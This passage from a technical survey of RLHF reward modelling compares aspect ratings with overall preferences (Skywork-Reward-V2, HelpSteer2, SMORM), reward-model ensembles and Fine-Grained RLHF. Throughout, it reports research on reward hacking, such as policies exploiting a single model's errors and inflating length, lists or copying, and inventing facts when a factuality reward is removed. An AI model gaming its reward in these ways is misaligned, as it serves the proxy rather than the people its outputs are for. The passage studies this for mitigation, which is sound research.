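The strongest results for overall labels come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. They trained a reward model on pairs that people had checked, then looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. Language models labelled these new pairs using human-labelled examples, and the cycle ran eight times. In a second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions of pairs without further human work.

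The resulting 8-billion-parameter model learned only from overall preferences, with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. It averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4 for ArmoRM. Style also distorted its judgements much less. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the better answer is concise and the worse one detailed, it scored 86.5% and ArmoRM 55.8%, even though ArmoRM explicitly corrects for verbosity.

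Most of that lead comes from the data. The same group's earlier overall reward model, also with 8 billion parameters, averaged 69.1, only slightly above ArmoRM. The comparison shows how much 26 million curated pairs can help, but not how well a similar effort spent on aspect ratings would have worked.

Overall preference labels are plentiful, but reliable ones still take human work. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated preference pairs, the model did no better than the one they had started with. In a smaller test, filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. A model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs outscored the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

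### The two kinds of label on the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* offers a fairer comparison, because its raters supplied both kinds of label for the same pairs of answers. They scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer in each pair and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. Ties were not allowed.

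Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models on these labels, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The models that learned from ratings minimised the squared error of their predictions. Those that learned from choices used the Bradley–Terry loss or a variant that takes account of the strength of the preference. The most successful variant was

−m log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

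where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so that a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Choices, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

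Only the first two rows differ purely in the number of aspects. Helpfulness here is close to an overall judgement, since the difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with raters' preferences. Training on helpfulness alone scored 0.6 points higher than training on all five attributes, and it removed the need to choose weights. However, RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, so a score near 93% has a sampling error of about half a point. It is therefore safer to conclude that the four additional ratings did not help than that they did harm.

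The other rows compare ratings with choices. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training did worst, but using the strength of each preference closed most of the gap. The two formats seem to carry different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, a distinction that a five-point scale misses. This may be why training on both worked best. After the second stage of training, moving the model's weights further in the same direction raised the score to 94.1.

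Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also had raters write down why they preferred an answer. Models trained to write out such reasons before giving a verdict scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for models trained to give only the verdict. The researchers suggest that a model can learn what makes an answer better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations. The dataset was small and the explanations were free-form, so more structured reasons might have worked better.

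In 2026, Wang, He and colleagues trained two versions of the same reward-model design, one on 19 kinds of rating and the other on overall preferences. Each version generates many possible reward values for an answer and averages them. Across six benchmark scores, the version trained on ratings averaged 66.2 and the version trained on preferences averaged 65.8. This near tie doesn't show that the labels are equally informative, because the rating data covered 569,000 examples and the preference data 273,000 pairs. Both versions also used a frozen network from an existing overall reward model, so even the version trained on ratings relied indirectly on overall preferences.

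The same benchmarks cast doubt on ArmoRM's advantage. On the original RewardBench, it had beaten the overall reward model it started from by more than five points. On these six mostly newer scores, it averaged 62.3, while the overall model averaged 64.3. When Wang and colleagues trained policies against each model's rewards, the overall model's policies also scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability.

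| Policy | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 59.4 |
| Trained against ArmoRM | 71.5 |
| Trained against the overall reward model | 73.6 |
| Trained against the new design, using ArmoRM's ratings | 74.8 |

The last row complicates the case for overall labels, since the best policy came from a reward model trained on the same ratings as ArmoRM. The ratings were evidently useful, and ArmoRM probably did worse because of how it learned from them or combined them. The differences are only one to three points, though, and other training runs might give a different order.

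### SMORM: training both together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose a compromise called SMORM, which learns from both kinds of label at once. One language-model network converts a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, f(x, a), which serves as an internal representation of the answer. Two simple linear functions, called heads, take this representation as input. The overall head gives a single score, s, and the aspect head gives a score mᵢ for each of K aspects. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

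average over pairs of −log σ(s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected))

\+ average over rated answers of Σᵢ (mᵢ(x, a) − ratingᵢ)².

The training loss combines the Bradley–Terry loss on overall preferences with the squared error on the aspect ratings. Both terms train the shared network, so learning from one kind of label can improve the head trained on the other. The two datasets need not contain the same prompts or answers, so a small set of ratings can be combined with a much larger set of overall preferences. After training, a developer can use the overall head's score, the average of the aspect scores, or the average of those two numbers.

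#### What the theorems establish

The researchers' Theorem 1 connects the two heads. It states that, for every answer,

average aspect score ≥ c × overall score − ε.

Here c is the average lead of chosen over rejected answers in the mean aspect score, divided by their average lead in the overall score. The constant ε covers the part of the aspect scores that the overall score does not track. The theorem assumes that the representations are bounded and varied enough, and that the aspect scores, taken together, do not fall as the overall score rises. The researchers call this last condition positive correlation and justify it by noting that people usually choose answers that are better on several qualities.

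A high overall score then guarantees a minimum average aspect score. With c = 0.5 and ε = 2, for example, an answer with an overall score of 6 must average at least 1 across the aspects, and an answer with an overall score of 4 must average at least 0. The second answer may still have the higher aspect average, because only the minimum rises with the overall score. A large ε lowers that minimum, which makes the guarantee of little use.

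The correlation assumption is reasonable for a whole dataset, and if the correlation were strong enough, one might even train on a single aspect. But the assumption concerns an average over pairs and a sum over aspects, so it can hold even when accuracy and brevity conflict in many individual pairs. Separate scores would be most useful for those pairs.

The proof also applies to any two linear heads that share a representation, so Theorem 1 does not explain why joint training should produce a better representation. A second theorem addresses this by showing that if both kinds of label depend on the same network parameters, each supplies information about them, and estimates of those parameters vary less from one training set to another. This reduces noise in the strict sense without using the aspects as separate rewards. The result assumes large samples and a network that can fit both tasks,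 so it still has to be tested in real training.

#### Tests on unfamiliar prompts

Zhang, Liu and colleagues focused mainly on out-of-distribution settings, where the policy's prompts come from a different source than the reward model's training data. They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on a set of 80,000 overall preferences and on the HelpSteer2 ratings of answers that also appeared in that set. The policy's prompts came from another collection, Unified-Feedback, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on that collection supplied the gold reward. They optimised the policy either with best-of-n selection or with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, which makes reward hacking easier.

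The researchers first trained an overall model and an aspect model separately and averaged their scores. Under PPO this helped, and the gold reward rose steadily along with the combined score. Under best-of-n selection, the combination did worse than the overall model alone. They blame the aspect model, which had too few high-quality ratings to learn from and whose errors carried into the average. SMORM did better than both the combination and the overall model in both tests. Its overall head alone did about as well as the average of its two heads, so the aspect ratings helped in training, but the aspect head was hardly needed afterwards.

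With 7-billion-parameter models, the ordinary overall reward model showed no clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, though SMORM still achieved higher gold rewards. The overall model's failure may therefore come partly from using very small models.

Further tests used reward models trained on Unified-Feedback itself. GPT-4o compared PPO-trained policies' answers to 500 prompts. It preferred the SMORM-trained policy's answers to those of the policy trained on an ordinary overall reward 75.7% of the time, with 0.5% ties. With ten times as many overall preferences and UltraFeedback in place of HelpSteer2, it preferred the SMORM-trained policy's answers 71.3% of the time.

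#### Which head gains more

Joint training also improved both heads' scores on RewardBench.

| Base model and training data | Overall head: alone → joint | Aspect head: alone → joint |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | 64.2 → 71.0 | 55.8 → 65.4 |
| 2B, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | 68.2 → 72.8 | 50.6 → 63.6 |
| 7B, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | 68.5 → 77.8 | 66.0 → 79.9 |
| 7B, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | 76.3 → 79.8 | 76.3 → 80.7 |

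The aspect head gained more in every case, so overall preferences helped the aspect scores more than aspect ratings helped the overall score. But the joint models trained on both datasets, and some of the improvement may come from having more data. In a smaller test, the researchers derived the overall choices from the same UltraFeedback ratings that trained the aspect head, so joint training added no new answers. The overall head still improved from 52.9 to 56.4 and the aspect head from 50.0 to 56.3, but this is weak support because the scores are so close to chance.

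Part of the aspect head's gain seems to come from less noise in the style scores, which cover complexity and verbosity. These scores should hardly differ between two RM-Bench answers written in the same style. In an aspect model trained alone, however, the difference between the two answers' complexity scores had a variance of 1.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness and 0.55 for verbosity. Including the style scores in the total therefore added differences that had little to do with quality. After joint training, the variances fell to 0.11 for complexity and 0.08 for verbosity, while the variance for helpfulness fell only to 0.62.

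Overall preferences can make up for a shortage of ratings. An 8-billion-parameter SMORM trained on 20,000 rated answers and 80,000 preference pairs averaged 90.4 on the four main parts of RewardBench. ArmoRM had the same average after training on about 585,000 rated examples. SMORM's newer base model may explain part of this result.

*Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on image editing, also gives a shared network two heads, but the second learns to write a critique instead of predicting aspect ratings. GPT-5 wrote the critiques for 200,000 training examples. Critiques are easy to produce in such numbers, but training on them exposes the reward model to GPT-5's biases, much as UltraFeedback's ratings expose reward models to the biases of earlier GPT models.

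## The case for averaging several models of the same judgement

SMORM reduces noise by training one network on two kinds of label. A reward-model ensemble needs no extra labels, because it combines the scores of several reward models that each judge overall quality and are trained on the same preferences.

### How far averaging reduces noise

Suppose n reward models score the same answer, each with an error of variance s², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. The variance of the summed errors consists of n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of r·s². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean score's error:

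variance = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/n.

If the models' errors are independent, their correlation r is 0 and averaging five models cuts the error variance to a fifth. If r = 0.6 and each model's error variance s² is 1, averaging five models gives a variance of 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68. Averaging ten gives 0.64, and no number of models can bring the variance below 0.6, because averaging doesn't remove the bias the models share.

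The effect of averaging on a policy can be modest. In the earlier example of choosing among sixteen equally good answers, one model overstated the winner's quality by about 1.8 points. The average of five models would overstate it by about 1.5 points if r = 0.6, and by 0.8 if the models were independent.

The same algebra shows how many independent models an ensemble is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

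By this formula, five models with r = 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models used as judges, which came from seven families and were released in 2024 and 2025. On 1,000 answer pairs from RewardBench, their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so the nine votes were worth about two independent votes. The majority verdict was right 92.7% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 99.5%. The best single judge scored 95.5%, but identifying that judge requires knowing the correct answers.

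*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found similar dependence among 21 judge configurations. Together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Family mattered less in Kohli's main test, on whether one sentence follows from another, where the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. The judges were prompted models, not trained reward models, but the results suggest that using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors.

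### Ways of combining the scores

The mean is the simplest way to combine an ensemble's scores. The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest scores are. Other rules are deliberately conservative, which means that they lower an answer's reward when the models disagree about it. One takes the minimum score. Another subtracts a multiple of the spread from the mean, with either the standard deviation or the variance as the measure of spread:

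reward = mean − λ × variance.

The choice of rule can change which answer wins. Suppose five models score three answers to the same prompt, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0.5 from every model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The four rules produce four different rankings. The mean puts A ahead of B because a single model gives A a high score, which is the kind of error a policy can learn to exploit. The minimum prevents this but also lets one model's low score rule out C, which the other four models score highest.

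All of these rules except the mean require the models to share a zero point, which Bradley–Terry training does not set. If one model scored every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than the others, the minimum would exclude that model's scores, and the variance would be large even if all the models ranked the answers the same way. *Helping or Herding?* solves this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, uses the same correction and warns that people often overlook it.

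Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean and the conservative rules from one formula:

reward = −β log(average of e^(−score/β)).

The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β nears zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus variance/(2β), so λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. The variance penalty can be too large when the scores are far from normal. In the table, the penalty gives answer A a reward of −1, although no model scored A below 0. The exact formula gives about 0.22.

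The spread is also hard to estimate with few models. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%. A conservative rule may therefore reduce one kind of noise while adding another.

### Testing ensembles against a gold reward

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of whether ensembles help when a language model trains against them. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained much smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters.

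The five members of each ensemble shared a pretrained base and training data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. The researchers optimised a policy of 1.4 billion parameters with PPO and with best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers per prompt.

With best-of-n selection, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 30% when labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores, or penalising their variance, showed no overoptimisation with either kind of label. Taking the mean led to overoptimisation with noisy labels, and the gold reward eventually fell as selection became stronger.

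Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, twenty times as large, and the policy then improved much less.

Disagreement among the reward models helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised their mean, but only by about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards answers that some of the models scored too highly.

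The design favours ensembles in one respect, because the gold reward model both produced the labels and scored the results. Any bias it had towards long or flattering answers therefore counted as true quality. The experiment can show how well ensembles handle noise and the limitations of small models, but not whether they correct biases in human judgements. On the other hand, all five members learned from the same flipped labels. Averaging would not have removed any false pattern they all learned from those flips, so an ensemble whose members had separately collected labels might do better.

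### Models with different pretrained bases

*Helping or Herding?* used human preferences for two of its three tasks, which were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with a news article. It also varied the ensemble members more. The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

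The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data of the kind they had trained on. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries, for instance, averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed more on summaries that one of them had selected. When one of these models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice an average of 2.21 points higher than a single random summary. The average gain was 1.96 points when other models fine-tuned from the same base scored the chosen summaries, and 1.68 when models with a different base did.

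Measured against the models with different bases, the selecting model overstated the gain by 0.53 points, and models with the same base repeated 0.28 points of that error. Under the simplifying assumption that the errors are normally distributed and equally large, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the errors of models that share a base. The true correlation would be higher if all five bases also had errors in common, because those errors wouldn't show up in this comparison.

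An ensemble with five different bases should therefore have less shared error than one built from a single base, and it performed better. The table shows the share of prompts on which the selected answer beat the starting policy's answer, according to a larger reward model. All the reward models used for selection had 3 billion parameters.

| Reward used for selection | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
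|---|---|---|
| One model, on average | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five models with one base | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean of five models with different bases | 90.0% | 81.6% |

When a separate language model, PaLM 2, judged the results, both kinds of ensemble still did significantly better than single models. Using different base models gave a further significant gain on summaries but not on assistant answers.

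The benefit was larger in reinforcement learning, where the policy can move much further from its starting point. The larger model gave these average rewards to assistant policies trained against 220-million-parameter reward models.

| KL penalty | One model | Mean of five, one base | Mean of five, different bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

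With a strong penalty, the three rewards work almost equally well. As the penalty weakens, the policy trained against a single model collapses. The policy trained against models with different bases does much better, though it also declines eventually.

A larger reward model was about as useful as an ensemble of smaller ones. At a penalty of 0.025, a single 3-billion-parameter model led to a reward of 2.32, and five 770-million-parameter models with different bases led to 2.29. The total number of parameters is similar, so training one bigger model is an alternative to training an ensemble.

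The results also support conservative rules less than Coste and colleagues' results do. For the 3-billion-parameter models with different bases, the mean won 90.0% of summary comparisons, the mean minus one standard deviation 89.5%, the median 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%. Conservative rules were slightly ahead on summaries only with smaller models, perhaps because those models' scores were noisier. That explanation would also fit Coste and colleagues' experiments, in which the mean failed with tiny models and noisy labels. More recently, *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with an ensemble of noisy judges. A method that encourages varied behaviour withstood the noise better than conservative ensemble rules did.

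#### Errors that every member shared

*Helping or Herding?* also looked for habits that policies acquired during training, and found several that even ensembles with different bases did not prevent.

| Task | What changed during training |
|---|---|
| Assistant answers | Lists appeared in about half of the answers, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data |
| Reddit summaries | Summaries became twice as long and copied passages twice as long from the post |
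| News summaries, rewarded for factual consistency | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers |

Little in the human preferences explains these changes. Raters slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, but the policies went far beyond anything in the training data. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the higher rewards for lists must have come from how the reward models generalised. The researchers suggest that the members of an ensemble give usefully different scores to answers close to the training data, but may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction further away. A conservative rule doesn't help then, because the members' scores are high and close together.

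For the news summaries, ensembles brought only small gains, and it made little difference whether the members shared a base model. A short summary without numbers contains few claims that could be false, and every model learned to reward such summaries. Averaging more factuality models would not have added a reward for being informative.

Both studies are early and used small models. The largest reward models they optimised against had 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters, and their numerical results may not carry over to current systems.

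### What a very large ensemble would converge to

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper by researchers at Apple, give a theoretical account of why ensembles reduce reward hacking and why they may fail to eliminate it. They start from a standard result. The policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

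π₀(a | x) × e^(r(x, a)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the size of the penalty. If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, the answer's odds against a correctly scored one are e^(1/β) times too high. That is a factor of 2.7 when β = 1 and about 148 when β = 0.2. Small errors therefore do much more damage when the penalty is weak.

The theorem about ensembles applies to n reward models drawn independently from the same distribution, for example by repeating a training run with new seeds. Let r̄ be the expected reward, averaged over all the models that the procedure could produce. As n grows, the gold reward of the best policy for the mean of the n models approaches that of the best policy for r̄. The bound on the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many models halves it.

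The researchers first prove that if two reward models give similar scores to the starting model's answers, the best policies for them must earn similar gold rewards. They then use the fact that the mean of n independent draws typically differs from r̄ by at most a constant times 1/√n. The first step needs bounded rewards, and its guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty β falls. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the constant in the bound can be as high as e^(2/β)/β, which is 7.4 for β = 1 and nearly 5 billion for β = 0.1. These are worst-case figures, but they mean that a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many models would be enough.

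A policy trained on the ensemble approaches the performance of one trained on the gold reward only if r̄ equals the gold reward. If every training run produces a model that gives higher scores to long answers, r̄ does too, and adding members brings the policy closer to the best policy under a reward for length.

This also helps explain why it is useful to train members from different pretrained bases. If all members share a base, r̄ includes the errors peculiar to that base. Using a different base for each member averages those errors out, but it doesn't remove errors that come from the preference data or from features common to all the bases.

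The paper contains no experiments with ensembles. The theorem also describes perfectly optimised policies, but in the paper's tests on summarisation and safety, PPO and GRPO fell well short of the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, while best-of-n selection came close to it.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models take about five times as much memory and computation as one. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduce both by giving one network three linear heads and taking the minimum of their scores. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model, this performed about as well as three separate models and required one pass through the training data instead of three.

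Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues go further in *WARM* (2024) and merge the reward models into one. They fine-tune several copies of the same pretrained model and average their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually remain compatible enough for the averaged weights to work. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model.

These methods save resources, but they make the models less independent. Heads on a shared network use the same internal representation, and weight averaging requires a common base, so neither method can benefit from different pretrained bases. A merged model also gives only one score, so there is no spread between scores to penalise.

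*RewardUQ* tested several methods that need little compute on newer models of up to 32 billion parameters. These methods included ensembles of small heads and ensembles of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a shared model. No method was consistently best, and the size and prior training of the base model mattered most. The study measured accuracy and confidence on fixed answer pairs and did not train policies, so it does not show which method best resists reward hacking.

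### Why aspect rewards are not an ensemble

Ensembles and sets of aspect rewards both give each answer several scores, but adding a model to an ensemble leaves the target unchanged. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), the paper that introduced MORLAIF, trains a separate preference model for each of several principles, so adding a principle changes what the policy is rewarded for.

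Disagreement among the scores also means something different when they measure separate aspects of an answer. Suppose answer A receives scores of 4 and 0, and answer B receives 1 and 1. A has the higher mean, 2 to 1. B has the higher minimum, and it also ranks higher under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, which reduces A's reward to 0. If the scores are two estimates of overall quality, caution about A is reasonable. If they measure accuracy and brevity, A may simply be an accurate answer that is too long. A developer may well still prefer B because they value balance more than the total, but that preference has nothing to do with uncertainty.

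Averaging aspect scores cancels some noise, but it may also cancel differences in quality. If the errors of five aspect models have a correlation of 0.6, averaging reduces the error variance to 68% of its original level, just as in an ensemble. But if the true qualities also have a correlation of 0.6 across answers, the variance in average quality falls to 68% too, and the signal-to-noise ratio does not improve. In an ensemble, the true quality is the same for every member, so the signal variance stays at 100%. Averaging aspects therefore improves the ratio only if the qualities are more closely correlated than the errors.

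*GD²PO* (2026) measured how often separate rewards conflict during training, counting a conflict when one reward gave an answer a positive advantage and another gave it a negative one. Conflicts were common across tasks and models, and those between helpfulness and safety persisted throughout training. Errors in the rewards may cause some of these conflicts, but a detailed reply to a dangerous request can be both helpful and unsafe, so even perfect reward models would give it conflicting scores.

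*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes disagreement among raters from disagreement within an ensemble and lowers the reward for both. If 55% of raters prefer one answer and 45% the other, five well-trained reward models should all predict nearly equal scores for the two answers, so the ensemble would show little disagreement even though the raters are divided.

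If several aspect models outperform one overall model, the improvement may come from having more models rather than from separating the aspects. A fair test would compare ensembles of equal size, such as twelve aspect models against twelve overall models.

A developer can also train an ensemble for each aspect. Suppose three accuracy models score an answer 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, while three brevity models score it −2, 0 and 2. The spread among the brevity scores reflects uncertainty, and a conservative rule can lower the combined brevity score to account for it. The gap between the average accuracy and brevity scores reflects a possible trade-off, which the developer has to settle by choosing weights. Five aspects with five models each would require 25 reward models, so this design would probably need shared networks with small heads, which would make the models' errors more closely correlated.

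## Are single-aspect labels and reward models less noisy?

Decomposition is meant to prevent some of the errors that an ensemble averages, because a narrow question should be easier for a rater to answer and for a reward model to learn. But raters might agree about relevance while a reward model trained on their labels still predicts it badly. Even a reward model that predicts relevance well might not be any better at picking good answers. Supporters of decomposition draw much of their evidence from the papers that introduced Fine-Grained RLHF and MORLAIF.

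### Marking errors where they occur

In their paper on Fine-Grained RLHF, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had a small language model answer ambiguous factual questions using Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. Raters marked three types of error in the answers. To measure agreement, two raters marked the same 300 examples.

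| Error type | Unit of text | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

The raters highlighted the exact words that contained an error, but they rarely agreed on where an error began and ended. The researchers therefore considered only whether each unit of text contained an error. Raters checked facts only in text they hadn't already marked as irrelevant or repetitive, so a digression that was also false counted as one error.

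For comparison, the same group of raters gave overall preferences. They saw four answers to each question and chose the better answer in each of the six pairs, after considering every error they could find. This took about six minutes per question, the same as the detailed labeling.

Wu and colleagues report that raters agreed more on each error type than on the overall comparisons, but they give no agreement figure for the comparisons. The percentages in the table also include agreement by chance. Correcting for chance leaves respectable but less impressive agreement. Raters marked 75% of answers as incomplete, and two raters who did so at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.6. About half of the sentence parts in the training data contained a relevance error, so 83% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66.

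Raters also agree more easily about one clause than about two whole answers. If an answer has six clauses and raters agree on each with an independent probability of 83%, they will mark all six the same way only about a third of the time. Some of the higher agreement may therefore come from judging less text at once.

### Rewards within an answer

Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each error type. The relevance and factuality models give +1 to a unit of text without an error and −1 to a unit with one. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score. The policy receives each reward at the last token, or word fragment, of the unit it applies to. The reward at token t is

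r(t) = Σₖ wₖRₖ(unit ending at t) − β log[π(t) / π₀(t)],

where the sum covers the reward models whose units end at t, wₖ is the weight of model k, and the last term is the KL penalty for that token. The main experiments used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

For example, an answer might have two sentences of two clauses each, with one irrelevant clause, one false sentence and a completeness score of 0.4. Relevance contributes 0.3 × (3 − 1) = 0.6, factuality 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0, and completeness 0.12, for a total of 0.72 before the KL penalty. An overall reward model might give the same total, but only at the end of the answer, so the policy would have to learn from many examples which clause and which sentence had lowered the reward.

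Fine-Grained RLHF therefore changes two things at once, because it splits the reward by aspect and also by position. Another experiment in the same paper shows how much position can matter. The task was to continue web text without becoming toxic, and toxicity was the only aspect. In one version, an automatic toxicity detector scored the finished text. In the other, the policy was rewarded after each sentence by

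toxicity of the text before the sentence − toxicity of the text after it.

These rewards add up to a constant minus the toxicity of the finished text, because the intermediate scores cancel, so their sum ranks texts exactly as the single reward does. Yet the worst toxicity score among four samples averaged 0.081 with rewards after each sentence, compared with 0.130 with one reward at the end. Rewards after each sentence also produced more fluent text. Better-placed rewards can evidently improve training without new aspects or less noisy labels.

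### Predicting completeness and predicting preference

The table below gives the accuracies of the paper's reward models on held-out examples. The last column shows roughly what a model could score by always giving the more common label, estimated from the training data for the first two rows.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy without reading the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 69.6% | 52% |
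| Factuality | 77.8% | 68% |
| Completeness | 70.9% | 50% |
| Overall preference | 57.2% | 50% |

Only the completeness and overall preference models can be compared directly, because both had to pick the better of two answers. Wu and colleagues take the gap of nearly 14 points as support for their view that holistic judgements of long answers are more ambiguous and subjective.

However, a program, not the raters, ranked answers for completeness. Raters wrote corrected versions of answers, and the program matched each part of a corrected answer to the most similar sentence in the passages. It did the same for four newly sampled answers, then ranked them by comparing their matched sentences with those of the corrected answer. The completeness labels thus depended on word overlap, a rule that a program applies the same way every time and that a model can learn by reading the passages. The overall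 labels were human choices, which involve disagreement. The two models also learned from different pairs, 6,821 for completeness and 14,981 for overall preference.

Noise in the test labels can lower a reward model's measured accuracy even if the model is good. If the model picks the truly better answer with probability a and a fraction f of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is

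a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f.

With one label in five wrong, a measured accuracy of 57.2% means the overall model picked the better answer 62% of the time. For its true accuracy to be 70.9%, about a third of the labels would have to be wrong. Noisy test labels alone probably don't explain the gap, but noisy training labels could also have made the overall model worse. The comparison can't separate that effect from the ease of learning a word-matching rule.

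The relevance model's errors show that a named aspect can still be vague. Wu and colleagues examined 20 of its mistakes, and all of them concerned background information that was neither a direct answer nor clearly off topic. The model rarely misjudged a direct answer. How much background a good answer should contain is partly a matter of taste, so the relevance labels kept some of the ambiguity found in overall preferences.

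### Better answers and competing rewards

Raters then compared answers to 200 test questions from policies trained with each kind of reward. They preferred the Fine-Grained RLHF answer 61 times (30.5%) and the answer from the policy trained on overall preferences 49 times (24.5%), and they called the other 90 (45%) ties. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. Still, the policy trained directly on overall preferences had no clear advantage, even though raters were judging overall quality.

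The difference was clearer on completeness, where Fine-Grained RLHF won 19.5% of comparisons and lost 9.5%. It also made fewer factual and relevance errors. The policy trained on overall preferences made fewer factual errors than the model it started from but more relevance errors, so an overall reward can evidently improve one quality while making another worse.

The researchers also retrained the policy with one reward removed at a time. The relevance and factuality columns show the share of units that the reward models classified as error-free on the development set, and the completeness column shows an average score.

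| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, because copied sentences are usually factual and add information, so they scored well on the other two rewards. Without the factuality reward, the policy answered briefly and directly but invented facts. The rewards conflicted even when all three were used. Relevance rose quickly for about 250 training steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose.

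The weights had a large effect. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average length from 75 to 110 and the share of sentences judged factual from 76% to 86%, while the relevance share fell from 64% to 43%. Wu and colleagues present this as a way to suit different users, but some weights could also make the policy worse than one trained on a noisy overall reward. They chose the weights for their main experiments by trying a range of values and looking for a balance in which all three rewards increased.

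### One preference model for each principle

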